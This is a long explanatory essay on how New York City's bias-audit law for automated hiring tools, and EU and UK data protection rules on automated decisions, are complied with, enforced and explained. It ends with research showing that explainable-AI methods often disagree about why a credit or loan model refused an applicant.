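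Software is not always a minor factor, either, when employers have many applications to sort. NYU Langone Health, in a comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, said it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year and needed data analytics to process them. It asked the city to consider exempting healthcare.

### 391 employers and 18 audits

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell students searched for bias audits in October and November 2023 in roughly the way a determined jobseeker would. The researchers had compiled a list of 511 employers, most of which had recently hired Cornell graduates, and drew 391 at random. The students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They recorded anything that might be an audit report or a transparency notice, which employers must give applicants about their use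 of an AEDT. The researchers then removed false positives, and Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

| | Employers | Audit reports | Transparency notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents in a form that met the researchers' understanding of the law.

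The study found no posted audit for the other 373 employers and lists seven possible reasons. An employer may not use an AEDT, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its software is out of scope. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have an audit and be keeping it private. It may have sent its notice to applicants by email or post, or put the documents somewhere hard to find. Some of these reasons are lawful and others are not, which is why the study calls the result null compliance. The lack of a posted audit therefore does not show that an employer broke the law.

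The 5% figure for employers with an audit is also a shaky estimate of visible compliance. The list included employers that the researchers had identified in a pilot search for audits, which would push the figure up, but hidden audits would push it down. Students who failed to find an audit had clicked through 19 pages on average, and only 31% of the documents that students thought might be audits were audits. Because the sample leans towards employers of graduates, it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

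Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and two of the others supplied audits the students had missed. The researchers could not test the 23 answers. One employer published a bias audit on its website under a long disclaimer saying that, in its opinion, the software was not an AEDT. Several employers posted notices saying that they did not rely solely on such tools. That alone does not exempt them, since software can also qualify if it outweighs every other factor or overrules a decision.

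*Null Compliance* recommends defining an AEDT by its function. Any system that turns data about jobseekers into a score or ranking would need an audit, whatever the employer said about how it used the result. Employers would lose the incentive to rely less on software, and some would pay to audit scores they barely look at. But a regulator could decide whether a system is covered from a purchase record or a product demonstration, without reconstructing how a manager made a decision. That seems a good trade for a law that depends on publicity, particularly as the audit is a fairly simple calculation.

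### Finding an auditor and getting the data

If the insurer accepts that its software is an AEDT, it has to find an auditor, who needs records that the vendor may hold. One auditor interviewed for *Auditing Work* in 2023 called vendors the only adversary in the process and said the team had to be "kind of aggressive" to get the data. Two others said that non-disclosure agreements between vendors and clients had blocked access. The law puts no duty on the vendor, so the auditor and employer have to rely on persuasion or the terms of the employer's contract.

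The auditor then has to choose which records to use. One interviewee said that the city's guidance hardly mentioned sampling and that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick rows that would "give stellar results", but denied ever doing so. A reader of the published audit would have trouble spotting such a selection because the arithmetic would be correct. Interviewees also said that some auditors inferred applicants' race or sex from their names, although the city forbids it. One client with no data on gender assumed an even split because the national population is about half male and half female, but that gives no information about whom the software selected.

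Some clients had trouble accepting the results. One auditor compared their reactions to the stages of grief, starting with the hope that they had sent the wrong data. Another had met clients who thought their software could not be biased because they collected no data on ethnicity or gender.

The interviewees disagreed about what makes an auditor independent. According to the study, some early audits were done inside the employer, by people who considered a separate department independent. The first draft of the rules might have allowed this, since it excluded only people involved in using or developing the tool. According to *Auditing Work*, the final rules require a third party with no financial stake in the product or the employer's results, a standard an employee would struggle to meet. But no public body licenses these auditors, so nobody routinely checks whether they meet it.

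Outside auditors may have conflicts of interest too. Many interviewees had audited companies they already worked with, and several also sold those clients advice on data or AI ethics. Two contrasted this with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Others thought these close relationships were useful, and one said clients needed help with their data before anyone could audit them properly. Two interviewees declined to call themselves auditors because they wanted to give advice, which they said paid better.

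The interviews covered a small group. The researchers sent 42 invitations, and some firms with published audits declined to take part, so it's unclear how common these practices are. But the interviews do show that someone in the industry could manipulate a result without breaking an obvious rule.

### Withholding the audit or dropping the tool

Once the insurer has its audit, it must post the results before it can lawfully use the software. *Null Compliance* reports that several audit firms told interviewers about clients who had commissioned an audit of a system within the law's scope and then declined to publish it. The study also found one employer that had posted an audit and taken it down before the students began searching. An archived copy contains impact ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories. The employer didn't answer the researchers' questions, and it may have removed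 the audit only because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

Employers have a motive to withhold audit results because a lawyer would use the same formula to begin a discrimination case, and Local Law 144 does not protect employers who publish from such a case. *Null Compliance* suggests that company lawyers may therefore see breaking the city law as the smaller risk, though it cannot prove that they gave this advice. Withholding would help to explain why only nine of the 386 ratios collected for the paper were below 0.8, when auditors told interviewers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level for some group.

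The fines for withholding are modest by comparison, at least if violations are counted narrowly. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports them as $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Each day can count separately, and *Null Compliance* calculates a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year (365 days at $1,500). The study notes that the statute doesn't specify whether a violation means one system, one job posting or one applicant. If each applicant counted, a large employer could owe far more.

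Even the narrow figure for a full year of the city's maximum fines exceeds the $365,000 that the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid in 2023 to settle a federal case over software that allegedly rejected older applicants. The city law is cheap to break because the chance of being fined is low. Federal enforcement against unintended discrimination has also weakened since *Null Compliance* appeared, so employers may now have less to fear from publishing, although private plaintiffs can still sue.

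Michael Schulman, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, told Columbia News Service that other employers had stopped using AI in hiring because of the law, even though the city was not enforcing it. One company in the *Null Compliance* survey said it still used AEDTs elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Dropping the software is lawful and may help applicants if the software was biased. But Schulman's clients worried that without it they would fall back on alumni networks and word of mouth, which have a poor record on diversity in private equity and investment banking. Local Law 144 requires no figures on how human recruiters treat the same groups, so it can't show whether applicants are better off without the software.

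Some companies did more than the law required. *Null Compliance* found 19 audits a month after enforcement began, including five from software vendors, which have no duty under the law. An auditor interviewed for *Auditing Work* said the law had prompted clients to write down how their AI systems worked and to discuss them internally. *Null Compliance* argues, perhaps rightly, that the law is most likely to change the industry through this kind of reflection, though applicants can't check whether it does.

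### What state auditors found at the city's regulator

If the insurer uses its software without an audit, Local Law 144 gives jobseekers no right to sue, so a fine depends on DCWP. The department relied mainly on complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a report on how well that worked between July 2023 and June 2025.

The fullest published account is Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts bias audits under the law and gains business when employers expect stricter enforcement. DLA Piper, the law firm that published *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), has a similar interest because it advises employers on compliance. The two accounts agree on the main findings.

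State auditors tested the complaints system by phoning 311, the city's information and complaints line. DLA Piper reports that three-quarters of the test calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt add that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law, and that the city's records did not list most of the calls as AEDT complaints. The online form had no explicit instructions for AEDT complaints.

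DCWP received two complaints about AEDTs in the whole period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026). Hoodline, a local news site, labels the article as AI-assisted, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain, but it fits the city's earlier statements. During the law's first year, a DCWP spokesperson told Columbia News Service that there had been no complaints. In June 2025, the commissioner at the time told the City Council that the number of complaints was not significant (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

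Lost phone calls probably explain only a small part of the low number of complaints. If three-quarters of genuine complaints were lost, as the test calls were, the two that arrived would imply about eight attempts, in a city with thousands of employers. A likelier explanation is that applicants can't see anything to complain about. Journalism professor Hilke Schellmann told Columbia News Service that jobseekers get a rejection, or silence, and never learn why. To make a useful complaint, an applicant would need to know that the employer used scoring software and how much weight it gave the score.

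DCWP carried out one review of its own, covering 32 companies whose bias audits Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had collected, and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt say these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. DLA Piper reports that DCWP had not used its own formal Enforcement Workbook or consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which has the technical expertise DCWP lacked.

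No court or tribunal has ruled on the 17 potential violations, and several may belong to the same company. Even so, the gap is large for two public bodies examining the same material. If the regulator and its auditor disagree this much about the employers that published audits, a jobseeker is unlikely to be able to judge an audit without help.

The comparison also leaves out the employers that matter most for null compliance. All 32 companies had published an audit, so they had already accepted that the law covered them, or at least acted as if it did. The state auditors also searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for other companies that might use or sell AEDTs. DCWP had rarely pursued such leads.

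### The city's reply

DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Mayuga's earlier testimony gives the second point some support. She said that the department lacked expertise in artificial intelligence and discrimination, and that the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources to fill the gap. She described its approach as "education-first".

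The first point is much weaker, because a department that waits for complaints and rarely receives one would see no evidence of widespread non-compliance even if it existed.

Of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, DCWP accepted ten in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt list what it agreed to do:

- publish clearer instructions for complaints, train staff across divisions and track each case to its end;
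- consult the Office of Technology and Innovation and review bias audits more thoroughly;
- monitor whether employers renew their audits each year; and
- use interviews, demonstrations of the software and system documents in its investigations.

The agency would not study why so few people complained or create a process for finding unreported violations. It also declined to fully investigate the potential violations that the state auditors had identified, but said it might look at some of them.

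The accepted changes should help applicants who already have grounds for a complaint and improve the checking of published audits. The refusals mostly protect employers that have published nothing. Once an employer posts an audit, DCWP knows when to expect the next one, but it has no similar way to notice an employer that has never posted. If the department keeps to this plan, publishing an audit will make an employer more likely to be investigated, so a transparency law will give employers a reason not to publish.

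Sources disagree about whether DCWP had the power to do more. *Null Compliance* says the law gives it no proactive powers of investigation or discovery. Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's finding that the law does allow proactive enforcement. The two positions may be closer than they sound, because the department needs no special power to read an employer's website or ask how it hires, though it would need one to compel an unwilling employer to hand over records. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) says that the DCWP commissioner can issue subpoenas, but it describes the power mainly in connection with the city's consumer protection law.

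### New management, same rule

Since writing that reply, the department has gained a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division under Mayor Zohran Mamdani, according to WilmerHale, a law firm that defends companies in such cases. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale counts algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to inventory their AEDTs. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that the administration's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws.

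For employers, though, the legal position has changed little. In July 2026 the city's page for the AEDT rule still showed the version that took effect on 5 July 2023. As of early December 2026, DCWP does not appear to have announced a fine under Local Law 144. Timko and Schmidt describe enforcement actions during the audit period as rare, with no follow-up to check that employers had fixed the problem.

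A bill before the City Council would create an Office of Artificial Intelligence Oversight inside DCWP. Council Member Julie Won introduced it in May 2026, and it had seven sponsors when Hoodline reported on it. The office would run an online complaints portal, inform the public and recommend enforcement, but it could not impose penalties itself. None of those duties would change the definition of an AEDT or require an employer to explain why it thinks the law doesn't apply.

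Levine may be able to start without a new law. If his subpoena power extends to Local Law 144 and the vendor is within the city's jurisdiction, DCWP could ask a vendor for a list of its New York customers, then ask each customer without a published audit how it uses the scores. Those customers could still dispute whether their use meets the law's definition, but the department would know who they are.

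## What European data protection law requires companies to explain

New York's bias audit shows how software treated groups of applicants, but not what it did with a rejected applicant's own application. In the European Union, the GDPR lets her ask the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process her data, and the controller has to answer. But the regulation spreads this duty over several provisions that do not quite match. For almost seven years after it took effect, lawyers disagreed about whether the answer had to explain the person's own case or only how the system works in general.

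### The text

| Provision | When it matters | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | The controller obtains someone's data | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions |
| Article 15 | The person asks what the controller holds | The same information, in the same words |
| Article 22 | Software alone makes a significant decision | Limits on such decisions, and a right to contest them |
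| Recital 71 | A court interprets Article 22 | A mention of "an explanation of the decision reached" |

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Recital 71 gives the refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A controller that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

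The binding list of safeguards in Article 22 does not include an explanation, which appears only in Recital 71. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that give its reasons. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself.

### The system or the decision

Suppose a credit agency starts everyone at 600 points and subtracts 40 for each late payment and 15 for each change of address in the past five years. A phone company rejects anyone below 500. The agency's file on Lena shows two late payments and two moves, so she scores 490 and the company turns her down.

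Lena would learn from a description of the system that late payments and frequent moves lower her score. She would learn from an explanation of her own decision that the agency took off 80 points for two late payments and 30 for two moves, and that she fell 10 points short. If she has moved only once, she should have scored 505 and got the phone, but she could discover that error only from the explanation of her own decision.

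Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, argued that the GDPR guaranteed no more than a general description of the system. The European Parliament had wanted to include explanation among the binding safeguards, but after the final negotiations it appeared only in a non-binding recital, which suggested that lawmakers had left it out of the safeguards on purpose. Articles 13 and 14 also apply when the controller obtains the data, usually before it has made any decision, so it can only describe the system. Since Article 15 repeats their wording, Wachter and colleagues thought it should have the same meaning. They wanted lawmakers to add a clear right to explanation, and feared that people would otherwise rely on one that didn't exist.

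Selbst and Powles (2017) argued in reply, in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, that "meaningful" information has to mean something to the person who receives it, who usually has no technical training. At a minimum, it should let that person use their other rights, including the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that anyone could separate the system from the decision so neatly. For example, if Lena knows the agency's rules and what is in her file, she can work out the 490 herself.

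Wachter and colleagues had the better argument about Article 22, because a court can't easily read back into a list something that lawmakers took out of it. Their argument about Article 15 was weaker, because a person can make an access request after the decision, when there is a particular result to explain, and it is hard to contest a decision without knowing the reason for it.

Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities in 2018 did not settle the matter, and each side could find support in it. The authorities advised controllers to find simple ways to tell people the rationale or criteria behind a decision, and said this need not involve disclosing the full algorithm. They described the information due under Article 15 as general, but also said it should be useful for challenging a decision.

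Only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the law in a way that binds courts in every member state, and it has to wait for a national court to refer a question. First, somebody has to learn that software made a decision about them, request an explanation, get an inadequate one and keep litigating. A court in Vienna eventually asked in 2022 what companies must explain, and the Court of Justice answered in February 2025.

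### Adding a human

Even a strong right to an explanation would be of little use to people affected by decisions that fall outside Article 22. Controllers must give information about the logic "at least" for decisions the article covers, and they could read this as the limit of what they owe. If an employee approves the software's output, the controller can say that the decision is no longer "solely" automated.

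The 2018 guidance said that token human review doesn't count and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. But the person affected sees only the decision, and can't tell whether the reviewer spent an hour on the case or clicked a button. New York's employers benefit from a similar difficulty when they say that a score does not "substantially assist" them, because outsiders can't easily check the claim.

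A group of mostly British drivers, helped by a drivers' union, went to court in Amsterdam, where the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola had their European data operations. They had asked for their data and for information about automated decisions. Some had lost their Uber accounts after the company accused them of fraud, which raised the question of whether those decisions were based "solely" on automated processing, as Article 22 requires. Uber told the Amsterdam District Court that its software flagged suspicious activity but that a specialist team investigated before anyone lost an account permanently. In March 2021 the court accepted this and held that Article 22 did not apply. It also found that Uber's system for matching drivers with passengers did not affect drivers significantly enough for the article to apply.

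The drivers did better against Ola. The company's software deducted money from drivers' earnings for trips it classified as invalid, with no employee involved. The court ordered Ola to explain the main criteria and the role they played in those deductions.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed much of the outcome. It held that Uber had not shown that staff involvement in the fraud cases was much more than symbolic. It also found that Article 22 covered other automated decisions, including some about allocating rides, setting prices and scoring drivers for fraud.

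Uber had described a human review to both courts. The lower court largely accepted the description, while the appeal court expected evidence of what the reviewers had contributed. The appeal court's approach makes "solely" a condition that can be checked, because the company, rather than the driver, holds the records. However, an organised group of claimants needed two rounds of litigation to get that ruling, and someone refused a phone contract is unlikely to pursue a case for that long.

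### When a score counts as a decision

A company can also avoid Article 22 by dividing the work with another company. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates people's credit scores and sells them to banks and other businesses. If a bank employee makes the final decision on a loan, the bank can say that it did not rely solely on software, and SCHUFA can say that it made no decision.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to take further action, so she went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

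The Court ruled in December 2023 that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives the score "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. The Wiesbaden court had said that an insufficient score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost every case. The judges were also concerned that if only the bank made a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain, and the person could demand information only from the bank, which generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

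The judgment closes that gap when a company automatically rejects everyone below a certain score. In Lena's case, the phone company turns away anyone under 500, so the credit agency has made an automated decision and must explain it. If the phone company's staff sometimes approved people with 480 points and refused others with 520, the agency could argue that the staff did not draw strongly on its score. Lena could not check that claim, and the agency itself might not know whether it was true.

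The phrase "draws strongly" shares some of the weakness of New York's definition, because whether the rule applies depends on what happens inside another company. But European data protection authorities can order a controller to provide information and can inspect its systems. With records from the phone company, an authority could compare scores with outcomes and see how often staff departed from the scores.

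### A contract for €10 a month

The case that settled the dispute about explanations began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a contract to a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing insufficient. The contract would have cost her €10 a month, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary on the case, adds that her credit score was good, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

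CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, and the dispute went to court. One court found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least by not properly explaining why it couldn't. The decision did not specify what the company had to disclose. When CK tried to enforce it, a second court had to determine what compliance required, and it referred the question to the Court of Justice.

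In February 2025 the Court held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach a specific result. The judges compared the regulation's language versions, which describe "meaningful information" somewhat differently, and treated the meanings as complementary. They also relied on the provision's purpose, reasoning that people need an explanation to express their point of view and contest the decision, as Article 22 allows. Selbst and Powles had made a similar argument eight years earlier. Because the Court found the right in Article 15, it didn't matter that the safeguards in Article 22 omit the word "explanation".

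The explanation has to let the person understand which of their data the controller used and how. The Court held that a controller cannot meet this requirement by sending only a complex formula or a detailed list of every step in the process, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. If Lena received the agency's source code or a hundred-page manual, she might still not find the wrong address.

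The Court suggested that a controller could tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The agency might briefly tell Lena that it counted two late payments and two changes of address, and that she would have passed with one fewer late payment or one fewer move. She could check this against her own records without seeing the formula.

According to the legal commentary on this part of the ruling, an explanation must include how different data would have changed the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union says in its press release only that providing this information "could in particular be appropriate". The press release is the safer reading, and it allows a controller to choose another method if the explanation is intelligible. Two credit agencies with the same formula could then give Lena different explanations and both comply. Under either reading, she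 may be unable to tell whether the explanation is true.

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its logic was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a controller that makes this claim must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Member states can't pass laws that generally deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. Austria's data protection act contained such a rule, which Austrian courts and the country's data protection authority can no longer apply in that way.

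CK might therefore still not see everything she asked for. The commentary calls the ruling a first step, since consumers have no direct right to the protected details. But an authority can now examine them, and if it has the scoring rules and CK's file, it can test the company's trade secret claim, which she could not do herself.

The Court of Justice interprets EU law but leaves the national court to decide the case, so the Vienna court still had to apply the ruling and settle what Dun & Bradstreet owed CK. As of early December 2026, no final order from that court appears to have been widely reported. The ruling binds courts across the EU that face the same issue, but only for decisions within Article 22, so it does not help people whose controller can point to a human reviewer.

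### The Commission reopens Article 22

Nine months after the ruling, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The part on the AI Act has already become law. The Council, where national governments sit, and the European Parliament must still agree to the data protection part.

The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (draft, February 2026) shows the Commission's wording alongside the Council's changes. The Commission wanted to replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed "only where" one of the three existing exceptions applies. The Court had already read Article 22 as a ban with exceptions in the SCHUFA case, so the change is smaller than the new wording suggests. In both versions, a controller may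 not automate the decision unless an exception applies.

The more important change was to the contract exception. At present, a controller relying on it has to show that an automated decision is necessary, and the 2018 guidance says it is not if a less intrusive method would work. The Commission would have applied the exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". Lena's phone company could then have automated its refusals even if a clerk could easily have reviewed them.

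The proposal did not change the safeguards in Article 22(3) or the duty to give information under Article 15. It might even have led to more explanations, because a company that can lawfully let software decide has less reason to add a token reviewer, and decisions made without one clearly fall under the duty to explain. But more people would face decisions in which no human took part until they objected.

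The February draft removed the change to Article 22. In March, the digital rights network EDRi welcomed this in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), describing the article as a key safeguard against harmful automated decisions, but still called for the whole package to be rejected.

The Council of the European Union's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft dated 22 June, restored the change. It keeps the opening about a person's right not to be subject to automated decisions, but includes the Commission's point about contracts. Under a new recital, a controller may automate a decision that a human could also take. The recital contains no preference for a human decision, but if several automated methods would work equally well, the controller should use the least intrusive.

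Governments did not adopt that draft in June. *Digital Omnibus*, an account by the industry association AAVIT, reports that Germany and seven other countries asked for more time. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Press accounts say Germany objected over matters such as trade secrets and cookies, not automated decisions.

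Summaries of the October position focus on AI training, cookies and the definition of personal data. Neither The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) nor White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* mentions Article 22. The June draft is good evidence of what governments were willing to accept on automated decisions, but it doesn't establish the wording they adopted in October.

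### Grounds for refusing a request

The summaries do mention access requests, which matter just as much because a person has to make one to get an explanation under Article 15. Controllers can already charge a fee or refuse if a request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), from the German trade publication KIberblick, reports that the Council wants to make it easier to refuse such requests, but notes that the Council's press release does not specify how much easier.

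In an earlier draft, the Commission proposed letting controllers refuse people who use the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data". This would have reversed the approach of the Court of Justice, which held in October 2023 that a patient was entitled to a free first copy of his dental records even though he wanted them for a possible claim against the dentist.

The Uber drivers' case shows why it is risky to judge access requests by their purpose. The drivers wanted their data to challenge the loss of their accounts and defend their rights at work. Uber argued in 2021 that they were abusing the right of access, and the Amsterdam court disagreed. Under the Commission's wording, Uber would have had a stronger argument. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) cites a European Trade Union Institute study that found the proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights.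 The institute has an obvious interest in the question, but the Dutch cases support its concern.

Both Council drafts dropped the purpose test and would instead let a controller refuse a request if it can demonstrate an "abusive intention", for example when someone offers to withdraw the request in return for a benefit. Companies do receive such requests, and this test is much narrower than the Commission's. However, the June draft added another example of abuse, a request made with "the intention to adversely affect a judicial procedure". Asking for evidence to use in court differs from trying to disrupt a case, and a judge would probably recognise that, but a person refused on this ground would first have to go to court.

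Parliament has not yet agreed its position. In June its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report. It largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The privacy group noyb's *Ranking* covers more than 1,000 amendments that members then tabled to the data protection and online privacy provisions. Both KIberblick and Rudl expect Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Negotiations with the Council can start only after that, so the current Article 22 and the two Court rulings will apply for some time yet.

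### Britain's looser rules

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's text when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with provisions that took effect in February 2026. A British controller no longer needs a contract, a specific law or explicit consent before it lets software make a significant decision. It can rely on almost any lawful ground for processing data, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

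In return, the controller must have safeguards that give people information about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention if they ask for it and let them contest the result. On paper, the duty to give information is clearer than anything in the EU's Article 22. Britain also kept Article 15, but its courts do not have to follow the SCHUFA or Dun & Bradstreet judgments, since both came after Brexit. The Act also limits access requests to what the controller finds in a "reasonable and proportionate" search.

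The Act also defines the disputed term "solely". A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and the controller must consider how far it reached the decision by profiling the person. This is close to the test that the Amsterdam appeal court applied to Uber. A minister can make regulations specifying when human involvement is or isn't meaningful. A regulator could check a reviewer's part in a decision if the regulations required her to record what she looked at and why she agreed with the software. But if her signature were enough, a company could avoid the safeguards by having someone sign its decisions.

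## Whether an explanation can be verified

Lena, the phone customer who scored 490 when she needed 500, can compare the facts in the credit agency's explanation with her own records. She will find it much harder to check whether the software treats those facts as the agency describes, because she sees only her own result.

### One refusal fits several rules

Suppose a lender looks only at whether an applicant has a high income and a long credit history. Omar has neither. The lender refuses him and gives low income as the reason. At least three rules would produce the same refusal:

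| Applicant | High income required | Long history required | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar: low income, short history | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| High income, short history | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| Low income, long history | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| High income, long history | Approve | Approve | Approve |

Omar sees only the first row, which is the same under every rule. If the lender requires only a long history, its letter is wrong, but he can't tell that from his own case. He would need to know what happened to the applicants in the middle two rows. Asking friends may not help much, since real lenders can use dozens of factors and any two friends probably differ in several of them.

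The lender, or a regulator with access to the software, can make the comparison in seconds by changing one entry and running the software again. Omar would have to change his actual circumstances and reapply, which could take years, and the lender may have replaced the software by then.

### Three sound methods, three reasons

Now suppose Omar knows for certain that the lender requires both factors. He still can't get a single answer to why it refused him.

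One method is to change the applicant's factors one at a time. If only his income were higher, he would still fail because of his short history, and if only his history were longer, he would still fail because of his income. By this method, neither factor made a difference.

Another method starts with an approved applicant, who has both factors, and removes one. The lender then refuses the applicant whichever factor is missing, so each factor is decisive by this method.

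A third uses Shapley values, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It adds the factors in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, there are two orders to consider:

- Income first: income adds 0, then history adds 1.
- History first: history adds 0, then income adds 1.

Income's share is therefore (0 + 1) ÷ 2 = ½, and history's share is the same. By this method, each factor accounts for half the difference between Omar and an approved applicant.

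All three calculations are correct, but each measures something different. A letter that mentions only his income could lead Omar to find a better-paid job, reapply and be refused again. He would learn more from a counterfactual explanation, which states a change in the data that would have changed the result. In his case, the lender would have approved him with both a higher income and a longer history.

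Lena's agency just subtracts points, so a late payment lowers her score by 40 points whatever else is in her file. The three methods produce different results when the effect of one factor depends on another, as it often does in machine-learning models.

### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies who used explanation software in their work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. One recalled two explanations of the same loan refusal that disagreed on whether a bankruptcy had counted towards the refusal or against it.

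The researchers then ran six popular explanation methods on models trained on four public datasets. Two of the methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, alter the input and record how the output changes. KernelSHAP uses those changes to estimate Shapley values. The other four rely on gradients, which measure how steeply the output rises or falls as each input changes.

The simplest of their measures takes the *k* most important factors according to each method and calculates what share of them the two lists have in common. One model predicted reoffending from seven factors, and the researchers compared the top five. Agreement looked fairly good, but any two lists of five out of seven share at least three factors, so the score could not have been lower than 0.6. Scores were lower on stricter measures that also depend on the order of the factors or the direction of their effect. For 10 of the 15 pairs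 of methods, the two rankings ran in roughly opposite directions for several defendants.

The methods disagreed more on records of 1,000 German loan applicants, which have 20 factors each. Disagreement was severe for a model that sorted news articles by topic, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. That model was an older kind of neural network, so the figure may not hold for current language models. However, some gradient methods consistently matched each other, and LIME and KernelSHAP gave very similar results on images.

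Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose. A bank's own experts may therefore be unable to say which explanation of a refusal is right.

### What this means for a legal duty

The methods measure different things, so it is fair to expect their explanations to differ, as they do in Omar's case. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) accept this in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, and argue that it is why the law should not depend on these methods. People want an explanation so that they can contest a decision or do better next time, and a false one helps with neither. But a complicated model usually has no single true reason for its result, even when an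 expert can inspect all of it. Each method summarises the model in its own way, and nothing in the model makes one summary the correct one.

Counterfactual explanations have a similar problem. On the German loan data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 of them for each applicant. They also found that, for a typical applicant on whom two models agreed, fewer than half the counterfactuals that worked for one model worked for the other. An applicant who follows a lender's advice could therefore be rejected again if the lender has since changed its model.

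Another experiment compared explanations of a tumour classifier that was 96% accurate with explanations of the same kind of classifier trained on random labels. The two sets were hard to tell apart, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that the model works at all.

Someone who can run the software on inputs of their choice can still check part of an explanation, but no one else can verify it. A counterfactual is the easiest to check, because a single run with the higher income and longer history will show whether the lender would have approved Omar. But Bordt and colleagues point out that anyone with this access no longer needs the explanation, because they can test directly for discrimination or other faults.

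This is a good argument for giving regulators access, but a weaker one against giving Omar an explanation, because he will never be able to run the lender's software and needs to know which facts to dispute or change. The argument also applies mainly to complicated models. Bordt and colleagues expect that much of their criticism does not apply to models simple enough for people to follow, though they knew of no research that had tested this where the two sides have opposing interests.

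*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead lets developers adjust how much explanation methods disagree while they train a model. That would spare a lender some awkward choices between methods. But two methods can agree and both be misleading, and Omar would still have only his own case to judge by.

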